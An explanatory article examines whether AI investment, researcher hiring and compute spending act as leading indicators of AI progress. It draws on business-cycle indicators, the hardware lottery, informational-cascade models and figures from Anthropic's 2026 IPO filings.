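# Investment and Research Talent as Indicators of Where AI Is Heading

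## What counts as a leading indicator of AI progress

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) try to predict what AI systems will be able to do and when. Some extend the trend in test scores, some survey researchers, and others track the money that investors and companies spend on research, the people they hire and the computer chips they buy. Forecasters track these inputs because companies have to fund and staff research before it can produce anything.

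A leading indicator is a measure that tends to change before the thing it is used to predict. The term comes from the study of the business cycle, the alternation of growth and recession in an economy. Economists have used leading indicators to forecast the business cycle for decades, so they know how often these measures fail.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists classify indicators by whether they change direction before, with, or after the economy as a whole. Building permits are a leading indicator because a builder needs one before hiring a crew or ordering timber, and, according to LibreTexts' *Leading Coincident and Lagging Economic Indicators*, construction typically moves ahead of most other activity. The number of people on company payrolls is a coincident indicator because it rises and falls at about the same time as the economy. The average length of unemployment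 is a lagging indicator because many people who lost their jobs in a recession find new ones only well into the recovery.

The Conference Board, an American business research organisation, combines ten leading measures into a single index. In its *Global Business Cycle Indicators Project*, the Board calls the index's timing irregular and "false signals" inevitable. Edward Steinberg, in *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators*, reports that the index turned down five months before the economy peaked in July 1953 and twenty months before it peaked in August 1957. In 1984 the index dropped sharply, but no recession followed. Anyone who waited for three months of decline before trusting it got no warning of the recessions that began in 1981 and 1990. In *About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index* (2024), the Board reports that the leading index had fallen by 3.0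 percent in six months while the coincident index grew by 1.0 percent. The Board dropped its forecast of a recession that year.

An indicator can correctly signal a turning point without showing how large the change will be. Steinberg also cites a warning from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which used to publish the index, that the size of a drop in the index does not predict the severity of the recession that follows.

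In AI, funding rounds and large chip orders are the closest equivalents to building permits, which are a leading indicator for the economy. A new model's test score is a roughly coincident indicator, and revenue is a lagging one. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research decides when the US economy peaked and when it reached bottom, so economists can check their index against agreed dates. Nobody sets such dates for AI. A forecaster who claims that money led progress therefore has to choose which event counts as progress, and a different choice can reverse the conclusion.

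### Direction, pace and leadership

A funding or hiring figure can be evidence about which direction research will take, how fast capability will rise, or which organisation will lead. A figure that helps predict one of these may be nearly useless for predicting another.

If investors put $500 million into a company that plans to train models by a new method, people with money at stake think the method is worth trying, and the company can now try it. The investment is therefore fair evidence about the direction of AI but poor evidence about the pace of progress, since the method may fail or only match what existing methods already do.

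Pace calls for totals, and totals need converting before they mean much. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) sets out the conversion from dollars to compute, the processing power that goes into AI. In symbols:

$$C_{AI} = \phi_{AI} \times h \times I$$

Here $I$ is a year's spending on computing, $h$ is the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys, and $\phi_{AI}$ is the share of the computing that goes into AI research. If spending doubles and a dollar buys 30 percent more computing, $C_{AI}$ grows to 2.6 times its earlier level, provided the share stays the same. If the share halves because companies move chips from research to serving customers, $C_{AI}$ grows to only 1.3 times its earlier level. The paper holds $\phi_{AI}$ constant and flags this as an assumption to examine, since outsiders seldom know the true value.

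Better algorithms also make AI more capable, so *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, uses "effective compute", which counts them as if they were extra hardware. According to *GATE*, one unit of compute can now produce results that took two or more units a year earlier. Capability could therefore keep rising while spending stayed flat, and a forecaster who tracked only spending would miss the increase.

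Total spending does not show which organisation leads, because every large company could double its spending without changing the ranking. Rankings also depend heavily on what one counts. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts "notable" models by developer, using a hand-picked database from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI comes first for 2025 with 19 models, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. For 2014 to 2025, Google comes first with 191 and OpenAI third with 59. The count gives every notable model equal weight regardless of quality, so Alibaba's third place in 2025 reveals little about whose best model is strongest.

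### Who does the research and who pays for it

Frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Neolabs are younger, research-led companies that raise money from investors before they have a product. They are usually founded by people who left a larger laboratory.

Much of that money comes from venture funds, which buy shares in many young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to pay for the rest. A funding round can therefore be a sensible bet on a method that will probably not work, as long as the payoff would be large enough if it did.

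Large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google build data centres and rent out computing. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and attributes this to these companies' building and to steady demand for training and running models. Google appears in the same report as both a leading model developer and a supplier of computing. Spending by such a company may pay for its own research, its customers' work, or both.

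Universities now build few of the leading models. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in the report, industry alone produced 87 and academia alone produced one. Universities contribute more by training the people companies hire. In 2019, about 65 percent of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry, up from 44.4 percent in 2010, according to Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021).

### The order of events in a research bet

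A hypothetical case shows the usual sequence. In January, a researcher at a frontier lab finds in a small experiment that a new training method reaches the usual test score with a tenth of the data. She and four colleagues leave in June to found a company, and investors put in $500 million in September. The company hires through the autumn, rents chips, and spends most of the second year on experiments, many of which fail. It trains a full model that winter, releases it in April of the third year, and earns its first sizeable revenue by December.

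| Step | What outsiders normally see |
|---|---|
| Idea | A paper, if the employer allows one; often nothing |
| Founding, or an internal team | A new company, once it announces itself; an internal team rarely shows |
| Funding | Large rounds, usually through the press; internal budgets stay private |
| Hiring | Job postings and changes on professional profiles |
| Compute | Big contracts and construction sites; the split between projects stays private |
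| Experiments | Almost nothing |
| Model | Little before release |
| Release | Access, price and test scores; much less about how the company built the model |
| Revenue | Listed companies' accounts; private companies' own statements and leaks |

The early steps are the most useful to a forecaster but the hardest to see. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reserves the word "indicator" for variables on which data exist. By that standard the January experiment is not an indicator, even though everything else follows from it. Funding is often the first step to leave a public record. If the laboratory had persuaded the researcher to stay by offering her a team and a budget, outsiders might have seen nothing until the release.

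The September round leads the release by nineteen months and lags the result that attracted the investors by eight. It gives the public early notice of a new direction that the researcher's former colleagues already knew about. Similarly, when a frontier laboratory raises money on the strength of its sales, the round lags the model that brought in the customers and leads the model that the money will pay for. Whether a figure is "leading" therefore depends on which event the forecaster has in mind. Economists know this effect well, and Steinberg notes that the ratio of the coincident index to the lagging index serves as a leading indicator of recession.

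Real cases don't always follow this order. Companies hire before a funding round closes, and a large laboratory may reserve chips years ahead, before deciding which experiments to run on them. Such a reservation indicates the scale of future work but provides almost no evidence of its direction.

Several leading developers no longer disclose how large their models are or how long they trained them, so Epoch AI estimates the training compute from the hardware and how it was used, or by counting the arithmetic operations that the model's design requires. When neither method is possible, according to Stanford HAI, Epoch AI may infer the compute from the model's test scores. Estimates inferred this way can't serve as independent evidence that compute is a leading indicator of performance.

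The time between a model's development and its effects varies enormously. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by people, distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is widely used and when it affects the economy. They point out that productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within two months. A funding figure that leads a capability by a year might therefore lead its economic effects by two years or by twenty.

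### How forecasters came to count inputs

For a long time, forecasters usually asked experts when machines would match human intelligence. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, argued for modelling the drivers of progress instead, including hardware and human effort. Because effort is hard to measure directly, he suggested counting years of research, adjusted for quality, and noted that people who modelled progress in clean energy had used funding as a stand-in.

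Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered which measures to use when they drew up a research agenda for the field. They used the Delphi method, in which organisers collect experts' written answers, pool them and send them back for another round. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 answered and 12 went on to score the resulting questions from 1 to 5. The most common suggestions in the first round concerned the "AI production function", which means measuring in detail what goes into AI research and closely examining what comes out.

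One question on the list was which indicators are most useful, with compute, talent, investment, economic impact and test performance as examples. The panel scored it 4.10 for importance and 3.89 for feasibility, against averages of 3.83 and 3.35. Only eight people scored it, so differences of a few tenths mean little. The panel gave its highest importance score, 4.62, to the question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress.

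Meanwhile, the data were becoming easier to get. The AI Index, which grew out of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, publishes a yearly report on investment, hiring, publications and test results. The measures in its 2021 edition moved in different directions. In 2020, according to Stanford HAI, private investment in AI rose by 9.3 percent, while the number of newly funded companies fell for the third year in a row. AI job postings in the United States fell by 8.2 percent. Yet language systems were improving so fast that they had begun to outgrow the tests meant to measure them. The pandemic explains some of this, but a forecaster who had only the job postings would have expected a slowdown.

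More recent work relies more on inputs. *GATE* uses effective compute as its core variable, on the grounds that few other factors predict AI progress at scale as well. Sarma and colleagues also treat compute trends and capital investment as predictive, and they give weight to investment because investors stand to lose their own money if they are wrong. They concede that forecasters of general AI have no resolved forecasts to calibrate against. How much weight to give this evidence is therefore largely a matter of judgement.

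## Why money and researchers might move before results appear

The case for forecasting AI from investment and hiring has four premises:

1. Progress needs money, compute and skilled people, and someone has to commit them in advance.
2. Those who commit them either know what will work or make it work by committing.
3. Outsiders can see the commitments before the results arrive.
4. The commitments don't come mainly from something else, such as imitation, cheap capital or high pay.

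A forecaster needs all four conditions to hold. If good research cost almost nothing, a breakthrough could arrive without any funding beforehand. Funding could also surge without a breakthrough following if investors merely copied one another.

### Paying for research in advance

Computer weather forecasting is a fair test of whether results need earlier commitments of money and researchers, because the idea came long before the means to carry it out. Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed in 1904 that the equations of physics could predict the weather. In 1922 Lewis Fry Richardson set out how to do it, but he calculated by hand and his forecasts were badly wrong. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) traces what happened once computers existed. In 1950 Jules Charney and his colleagues got the method to work by running it for 33 days and nights on the ENIAC, a computer that the US Army had paid for.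 They needed about 24 hours of computing to forecast 24 hours of weather. Several countries then tried to turn the experiment into a routine service.

| Country | Computer available to the forecasters | First operational computer forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | End of 1953 | 1954, during military exercises |
| United States | 1955 | 1955 |
| Japan | 1959 | 1959 |
| United Kingdom | 1959 (borrowed machines before that) | 1965 |

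In all four countries the computer came before the forecasts or in the same year, so the commitment seems to have been necessary. But it was a poor predictor of when results would come. Japan's meteorologists were producing forecasts within the year, while the British took another six years and began only after a new director announced a date that his staff thought too early. Even in the United States, computer forecasts didn't start to beat human forecasters until about 1960. Yang also attributes the American results partly to luck, because the Americans had chosen a simplified model of the atmosphere that happened to suit the weather over their eastern seaboard much better than British weather.

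A field can benefit from money spent for other purposes. The ENIAC was a military machine, and companies developed graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games and animation. GPUs later made modern neural networks practical, and *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes their use in AI as a fluke. A forecaster in 2005 who added up all spending on neural networks would have left out the spending on GPUs, one of the investments that mattered most.

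The cost of achieving a result can also fall quickly. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project, which used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, with a paper published a year later that solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Someone had to pay for the first result, but its cost is a poor guide to what the next team will need.

### Two teams and a billion dollars

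Funding can precede success for two reasons. The commitment can produce progress by paying for chips and researchers' time. It can also reveal what the investor or researcher already knew.

Suppose two teams that look equally good from outside each receive $1 billion. One gets it from an investor who has seen its unpublished result, and the other wins it in a lottery. If both succeed while similar teams without money fail, the money explains their success and the investor's private knowledge made no difference. If only the investor's team succeeds, the investor probably knew something. The money may still have been necessary, but finding out would require watching a team with an equally good result and no funding. If both fail, $1 billion was not enough, and the unpublished result was less promising than it looked. If only the lottery team succeeds, either the investor's information was worthless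 or the lottery team was lucky, and one pair of teams is not enough to tell which.

With hundreds of teams, one could measure this. Suppose 10 percent of unfunded teams succeed, compared with 25 percent of teams funded by lottery and 40 percent of teams chosen by informed investors. The money adds 15 percentage points, and the investors' selection adds another 15. Someone who compared only the investors' teams with unfunded ones would attribute all 30 points to the money.

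A forecaster who only wants to know whether a funded team will succeed can use the 40 percent regardless of where it comes from. Its source matters when the forecaster decides what to look at. On the causal route, the amount matters, the funder's identity doesn't, and the money has no effect until the team spends it. On the informational route, the most important facts are who invested and what they had seen, so ten million dollars from someone who has watched the system run may be better evidence than a billion from someone who has only watched a presentation. All of that evidence is available on the day of the decision, even if the team never spends a dollar.

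Nobody hands out billions by lottery, so the evidence for each route is indirect.

### What more effort buys

Economists often describe research with a production function, an equation that relates what goes in to what comes out. A simple one is

$$Y = A \times E^{\beta}$$

where $Y$ is research output, $E$ is effort (measured in money, compute or years of work), $A$ is how productive effort is in the chosen direction, and $\beta$ sets how quickly returns diminish. If $\beta$ is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies output by $2^{0.5}$, or 1.41. Doubling the output takes four times the effort, and a tenfold increase takes a hundred times.

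The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and a real estimate depends heavily on the choice of measure. In an image recognition example from Hooker, the number of parameters (the adjustable values that a network learns) rose from 21.8 million to 41.1 million between two versions of a network called Inception, and accuracy on a standard test rose from 78.8 to 80 percent. If we treat parameters as the effort and accuracy as the output, $\beta$ is about 0.02. If we use the reduction in errors as the output instead, $\beta$ is about 0.09, nearly four times as high.

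In 2020, Hooker took such figures as a sign that extra parameters were becoming poor value, and doubted that laboratories could keep adding them. But progress can be fast despite low returns if effort grows fast enough. With $\beta$ at 0.5, an industry that triples its effort every year raises its output by 73 percent a year. By the same equation, output levels off when spending does, unless $A$ rises. A forecaster can therefore learn more about the pace of progress from the growth of spending than from its level.

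$A$ is hard to estimate because outsiders can't observe it directly. If investors double the budget but move it to a direction where effort is half as productive, output falls to 0.71 times its earlier level. In this equation, the informational route consists only of investors with real knowledge putting money where $A$ is high.

### The hardware lottery

Commitments also change $A$ itself. Hooker's "hardware lottery" is the tendency of a research idea to win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

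Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, but the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as a promising direction. Training one consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. An ordinary processor of the time moved data to and from memory through a single channel, which was too slow for training a network with many layers. Most of the specialised machines built in the 1980s and early 1990s suited logic programming instead. In the 2000s, researchers began to use GPUs, which carry out many simple operations at once. They could then train deeper networks, so effort spent on the idea became far more productive even though the idea itself had hardly changed.

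Chip designers optimise for methods that are already winning, because those methods have customers. According to Hooker, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it pays off only if it stays in use for more than three years. She cites a 2019 paper by Barham and Isard on capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition. These networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips, which suit the standard designs.

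This makes a large chip order fairly good evidence of where AI is heading, regardless of what the buyer knows. The buyer will spend the next few years working on methods that run well on those chips, which will help those methods improve. The order is not evidence that a neglected method would have done worse. Hooker admits that this is hard to check, because nobody can rerun the history of an idea on different hardware.

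*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that research can also shape hardware, and advises researchers to create a market for hardware that is not yet widely available by writing algorithms for it. This works best for groups with time and money to spare, and researchers still have reason to favor methods that suit existing hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about current chips, which suit transformers, the design behind today's large language models. Text diffusion, which typically refines a whole passage over several steps, could be better in the long run and still lack efficient hardware.

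### Whether industry narrowed AI research

If money pulls researchers towards a few methods, the variety of published research should shrink. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for this in a public archive of 1.84 million preprints. They picked out the AI papers, used software to group words that tend to appear together into topics, and measured the diversity of those topics in three ways: how evenly papers were spread across topics, how far apart the topics were, and a combination of the two. The measures that include evenness rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Most versions of the measure based only on distance levelled off earlier.

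Klinger and colleagues drew random samples of 1,000 papers and found that those with a company author covered a narrower range of topics on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, online recommendations, advertising and making GPUs run faster, while academics did relatively more on medicine, ethics and law. Papers with a company author also averaged 26.5 citations, against 13.6 for other papers, and still received more after the researchers allowed for topic, year and the size of the collaboration.

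These results don't show that industry narrowed the field. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and say it doesn't establish the causal effect of companies. Companies took part in fewer than 20 percent of the papers, so they could have narrowed the field only by influencing others. Some of the narrowest organisations were leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford. When the researchers compared 188 organisations directly, companies came out narrower in all twelve calculations that took evenness into account, but only three of the differences were statistically significant.

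Collaboration is one plausible way for companies to influence academic research. Klinger and colleagues found that 60 percent of company papers also had an author from a university or another educational institution. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, later compared papers and their published code in several areas of AI, and found that mixed teams were closer to industry in the questions they chose and the way they worked. Purely academic teams still differed clearly from both mixed and company teams. Mixed teams were also more successful, which gives academics a reason to join them but could equally mean that companies pick successful academics as partners.

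Narrowing complicates forecasts of pace because concentrated money can speed up the favoured direction while slowing the field as a whole. Suppose that $\beta$ in the production function is 0.5, and that four directions are equally promising and their results add up. Four units of effort in one direction produce two units of output, while one unit in each of the four produces four in total. Real directions are seldom equally promising, and Klinger and colleagues accept that some diversity may only reflect academics who lack the skills or equipment for better methods.

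### Star scientists and the first biotechnology firms

The best-known test of the informational route comes from biotechnology. The industry grew out of a discovery Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made in 1973. Over the following years, new firms appeared in some parts of the United States but not others, although economic theory suggests that anyone with money and access to the published science could have started one anywhere.

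In *Intellectual Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises* (1994; final version published in the *American Economic Review*, 1998), Zucker, Darby and Brewer tested whether the location of "star" scientists, the most productive researchers in the field, predicted where and when biotechnology firms began. The firms began and grew where the stars worked, which suggests that the stars' knowledge was hard to copy from published papers. In a press release on Newswise, Brewer described the scientists as crucial to moving the technology from the laboratory into business.

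A rival explanation is that founders simply went where other founders had gone. *Fundamentals or Population Dynamics and the Geographic Distribution of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises* compared the two explanations for 1976 to 1989. Models based on the number of existing firms and recent foundings described the totals adequately but were poor at predicting where the industry would grow, while models that included scientists' knowledge could predict both where and when it would grow. This is evidence against pure imitation, at least in one industry.

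The study supports a narrower conclusion than people who track AI researchers sometimes want. It predicted the founding of firms, which is itself a commitment made several steps before a working drug exists. The stars also brought rare skills to the firms near them, so their location partly caused what followed, rather than only revealing where the opportunities were. A forecaster also has to identify the stars at the time, which is harder than recognising them afterwards.

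The signal was also temporary. In *Star scientists and institutional transformation*, Zucker and Darby (1996) estimate that the stars' knowledge had extraordinary value for some 10 to 15 years after the 1973 discovery. If that value fell because others gradually learned the techniques, then a star's move is most informative while a method is new and few people can make it work. In AI, a researcher's move to a young field such as robotics would then be more informative than a move between two companies that train similar language models.

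### What outsiders can see

Commitments help a forecaster only if they become visible before the result does. They can become visible late, as in the hypothetical case of the researcher who leaves to found a company. According to Hooker, chip designers are especially secretive because a leak can ruin a firm. Outsiders may therefore get no warning of a new chip during the two or three years in which its designers are betting on a method.

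Outsiders can also learn from press reports who invested and how much, but they can rarely tell whether an investor spent a month testing the system or signed after hearing that a famous fund had already agreed. In the second case, the investor's decision adds almost no evidence beyond the famous fund's.

### Cheap capital and high pay

When money is plentiful, investors can be less selective, so a funding round can become weaker evidence that a method will work. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how much more probable it is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose investors normally fund 60 percent of the methods that would work and 20 percent of those that wouldn't. A funding round is then three times as likely for a method that works. If cheap capital raises those figures to 90 and 60 percent, the ratio falls to 1.5, even though investors fund more of the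 methods that would work.

Pay has a similar effect on researchers' moves. A modest offer mostly attracts people who believe in the work, but a large enough one also attracts people who don't, and their moves show mainly that the employer has money. Funding and hiring still contribute to progress in these cases, because the company gets the chips and staff. A boom in cheap capital can therefore leave funding useful for forecasting the pace of progress while making it much worse evidence of which method is right.

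### How investors can follow one another into a mistake

Herding means copying other people's choices instead of acting on one's own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that even perfectly rational people can end up ignoring their own information. The paper calls this an informational cascade.

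Their model can be applied to investors who decide in turn whether to fund a new method. The method is equally likely to work or fail, and investing pays only if the chance that it works is above one half. Each investor makes a private assessment that is right 70 percent of the time and sees what earlier investors did, but not what they thought.

The first investor follows her own assessment. If the second investor's assessment agrees with her choice, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two assessments cancel out and leave even odds, so he tosses a coin.

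Suppose the first two investors have invested and the third investor's assessment is unfavourable. If the method works, the probability that the first two would both invest is 0.595, the sum of 0.49 (both assessments were favourable) and 0.105 (the second was unfavourable but the coin came up for investing). If the method doesn't work, the probability is 0.195. The two investments are therefore about 3.05 times as likely if the method works. The third investor multiplies that ratio by 0.3/0.7 to account for his own unfavourable assessment, which leaves odds of 1.31 to 1, or a 57 percent chance that the method works, so he invests despite that assessment.

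The fourth investor realises that the third would have invested anyway, so she learns nothing from that investment and faces the same calculation. So does everyone after her. If the first two had declined, everyone after them would have declined for the same reason.

When the first two investors make different choices, which happens 21 percent of the time, their information cancels out and the process starts again with the third. The probability that a cascade eventually settles on the wrong choice is therefore

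$$\frac{0.195}{1 - 0.21} \approx 0.247$$

or about one in four. A wrong cascade can be a rush into a method that fails, which gives the forecaster a false alarm, or a general refusal to fund one that works, which gives a miss. Cascades also start early. After only ten investors, the chance that none has begun is about 0.04 percent.

A single investor in this model is right 70 percent of the time, and a cascade of any length is right only about 75 percent of the time. If eleven investors published their assessments and followed the majority, they would be right 92 percent of the time. Cascades are less accurate because investors' decisions stop revealing their own assessments after the first few. A forecaster who counts fifty investors as fifty pieces of evidence can therefore greatly overestimate the evidence, since if a cascade begins after the first two, the other forty-eight add nothing.

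A respected leader can make matters worse, because if the most accurate investor decides first, everyone else follows and the whole market reflects one person's opinion. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that later investors can be better off when the first is slightly less accurate than they are, because the second then makes his own decision and others can learn from it. They also show that a better-informed person who arrives late may break a cascade by acting on her own information. So a well-informed researcher who leaves a fashionable, richly funded direction for an unpopular one gives a forecaster more information than the next researcher to join the crowd.

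The model omits that real investors choose how much to invest and at what price, and both choices reveal more than a yes or no. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by Lee in which people who can choose from a continuous range of actions generally converge on the right one. Romano's *Informational cascades in financial economics* reviews models of financial markets in which cascades can still arise despite prices. The basic model also ignores other reasons for herding, such as reputation. A manager may copy others because a failure that everyone shares looks less like her own fault.

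### What can break a cascade

The strongest reply to the worry about herding is that, in the model itself, new public evidence can easily overturn a cascade. A cascade rests on the information of only one or two early investors, however many join later. One unfavourable public result, even one slightly less reliable than a private assessment, is enough to make the next investor rely on her own judgement again. If public evidence keeps arriving, investors eventually settle on the right choice.

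Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how public information affects the chance of a correct cascade when private assessments are right 75 percent of the time. With no public information, the chance that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade is 0.81. An average of one public release per thousand people raises it to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98. They cite 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village as a possible real case. The share planting a new hybrid seed with three times the yield rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent in 1949 because the villagers had decided that the maize tasted worse.

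AI has a steady supply of such evidence because companies release models and outsiders test them. A rush of money into a failing method should therefore end sooner if its developers have to release something than if they can work in private for years. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research since, still lists fragility and inaccurate decisions among the theory's main predictions.

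However, herding is fragile in this way only when people copy others for information. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast it with cases in which a choice becomes more valuable as more people make it, as when a video format attracts more films, so conformity grows more rigid with each new adopter. The hardware lottery is an example. Once companies have bought chips, written software and trained staff for one method, a newcomer gains by choosing it even if she privately thinks another method is better. A direction that began as a fragile cascade can become entrenched this way, and a disappointing test result that would have driven away early investors may no longer be enough to justify the cost of switching.

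## Funding: what the figures count and what they say about speed

News reports use "AI investment" for several things. In a venture round, investors pay for new shares in a private company. A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. A compute commitment is a contract to buy or rent processing power in future. Research expense is what a company's research cost over a period, including salaries and computing.

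The same money can appear in more than one of these categories. If a laboratory raises $1 billion and spends it on renting chips for experiments, the $1 billion is counted first as a venture round and then as a research expense. The owner of the chips has already reported buying them as capital expenditure, so adding up the three figures would count the same experiments three times.

| Figure | Already paid | Only promised | Evidence about direction | Evidence about pace |
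|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture round | Instalments received so far | Later instalments and "up to" amounts | Fair, if the company pursues one method | Weak for a single company |
| Valuation | Only the price of the shares sold | Nothing | Weak | Weak |
| Capital expenditure | Past quarters | The plan for the rest of the year | Weak, since most chips can run many methods | Fair, after a delay |
| Compute commitment | Usually little | Nearly everything, with varying rights to cancel | Some, from the type of chip | Fair for scale, if the contract holds |
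| Research expense | Nearly everything | Nothing | Weak, since few companies split it by project | Good, but late and rarely public |

### Rounds and valuations

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, so outsiders can now compare its funding headlines with its accounts. When it announced a $30 billion round earlier in the year, Anthropic said the total included part of the investments that Microsoft and Nvidia had already announced. Microsoft's was worth up to $5 billion and Nvidia's up to $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. Adding the headline figures gives $45 billion, which double-counts whatever part of the $15 billion was included in the round.

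A funding round also doesn't show that the company has spent the money. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, equal to 93 percent of that total, according to figures in The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company had spent very little money. Customers paid for much of its computing. The rounds still mattered, because a company with that much cash can get contracts that suppliers would refuse to sign with a poorer one.

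Valuations are further removed from research. In November Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values the company at about $1.1 trillion at that price, counting the shares then in existence, or $1.5 trillion including shares that employees and others may receive later. These valuations apply the price paid for the shares sold to all the company's shares. Anthropic itself received about $79.4 billion from the sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

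The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026) reports that they closed at $82.79 on 25 November, just below the offer price. The company's valuation had risen and then fallen by about half a trillion dollars within a week, without changing how much money it had to spend on research.

### How a few deals dominate the totals

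According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI came to need more money than many venture firms could provide, and in 2024 Menlo Ventures had to raise a special $750 million fund from many small investors to invest more in Anthropic. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia took stakes in both laboratories.

Total funding for a year can therefore move in the opposite direction from funding for most companies. Suppose 2,000 AI companies raise $50 billion one year, and the next year one laboratory raises $60 billion and the rest raise $40 billion. Total funding has doubled, but nearly all the companies are sharing 20 percent less money. Anthropic's $30 billion round equals 1,500 rounds of $20 million.

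Total funding is a poor guide to the direction of AI, because one established laboratory can double the total, while early funding of unusual methods, including most neolab rounds, barely changes it. The number of companies funded and the median round size are better guides. The total is less misleading about pace, since a dollar buys about as much computing for a large laboratory as for a small one.

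Capital expenditure is similarly concentrated. CTech's *The trillion-dollar AI buildout is creating a cash crunch* forecasts that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta will invest at least $700 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, out of an industry total that could pass $1 trillion. The total would fall noticeably if just one of the four postponed a few large sites.

### What Anthropic has spent

Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September. Its report in Business Standard, *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs for 2025 at $7.33 billion, about three times the 2024 figure. That was 58 percent of total operating expenses of $12.65 billion, which supports using money as a stand-in for compute, although the other 42 percent went to salaries, marketing and everything else.

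These costs cover research and serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports the two separately for the first half of each year.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
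| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Total spending on compute grew 3.8-fold, but the research portion grew 4.9-fold because its share of the total rose from about 52 to 66 percent. That share is $\phi_{AI}$ in the equation that converts dollars to compute, and a forecaster who held it constant would have understated the growth of research compute by more than a fifth. The estimate is rough, since Anthropic runs all its work on one shared compute pool and doesn't explain how it divides that pool. Internal use also includes Claude writing ordinary company software.

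Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure accelerated in the third quarter. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that these expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, in the first nine months of the year. That implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion and a third-quarter total of about $9.8 billion, more than in the first half. But the amount of computing probably grew less than the spending, because Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing when customers wanted more than it could supply. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), short-term computing costs significantly more than the company's long-term contracts.

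Anthropic's capital expenditure leaves out nearly all of what it has committed to spend on chips and buildings, because it rents them and other companies buy them. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

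### What Anthropic has promised

Press figures for Anthropic's future commitments range from about $500 billion to about $900 billion, mostly because they include different contracts.

| Total | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Draft prospectus, reported in September | Deals with six partners |
| $542–567 billion | October filing, as Fortune added it up | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion of chips reserved for 2028–2031 |
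| $782–807 billion | October filing, as Tom's Hardware added it up | Every deal with a stated or estimated price |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total, 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases with fixed sums |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total, 10 November | The same, updated |

The deals listed in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be* add up to about $518 billion. Anthropic had promised at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, and had leased $161.2 billion of equipment through arrangements with the chip company Broadcom. Those four come to $413.7 billion, or 80 percent of the total, which matches the share that Reuters described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The rest is up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, under a deal Anthropic could largely cancel at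 90 days' notice, and about $20 billion for the chip company AMD. Reuters called the total "at least" $518 billion, although it includes the maximum for xAI.

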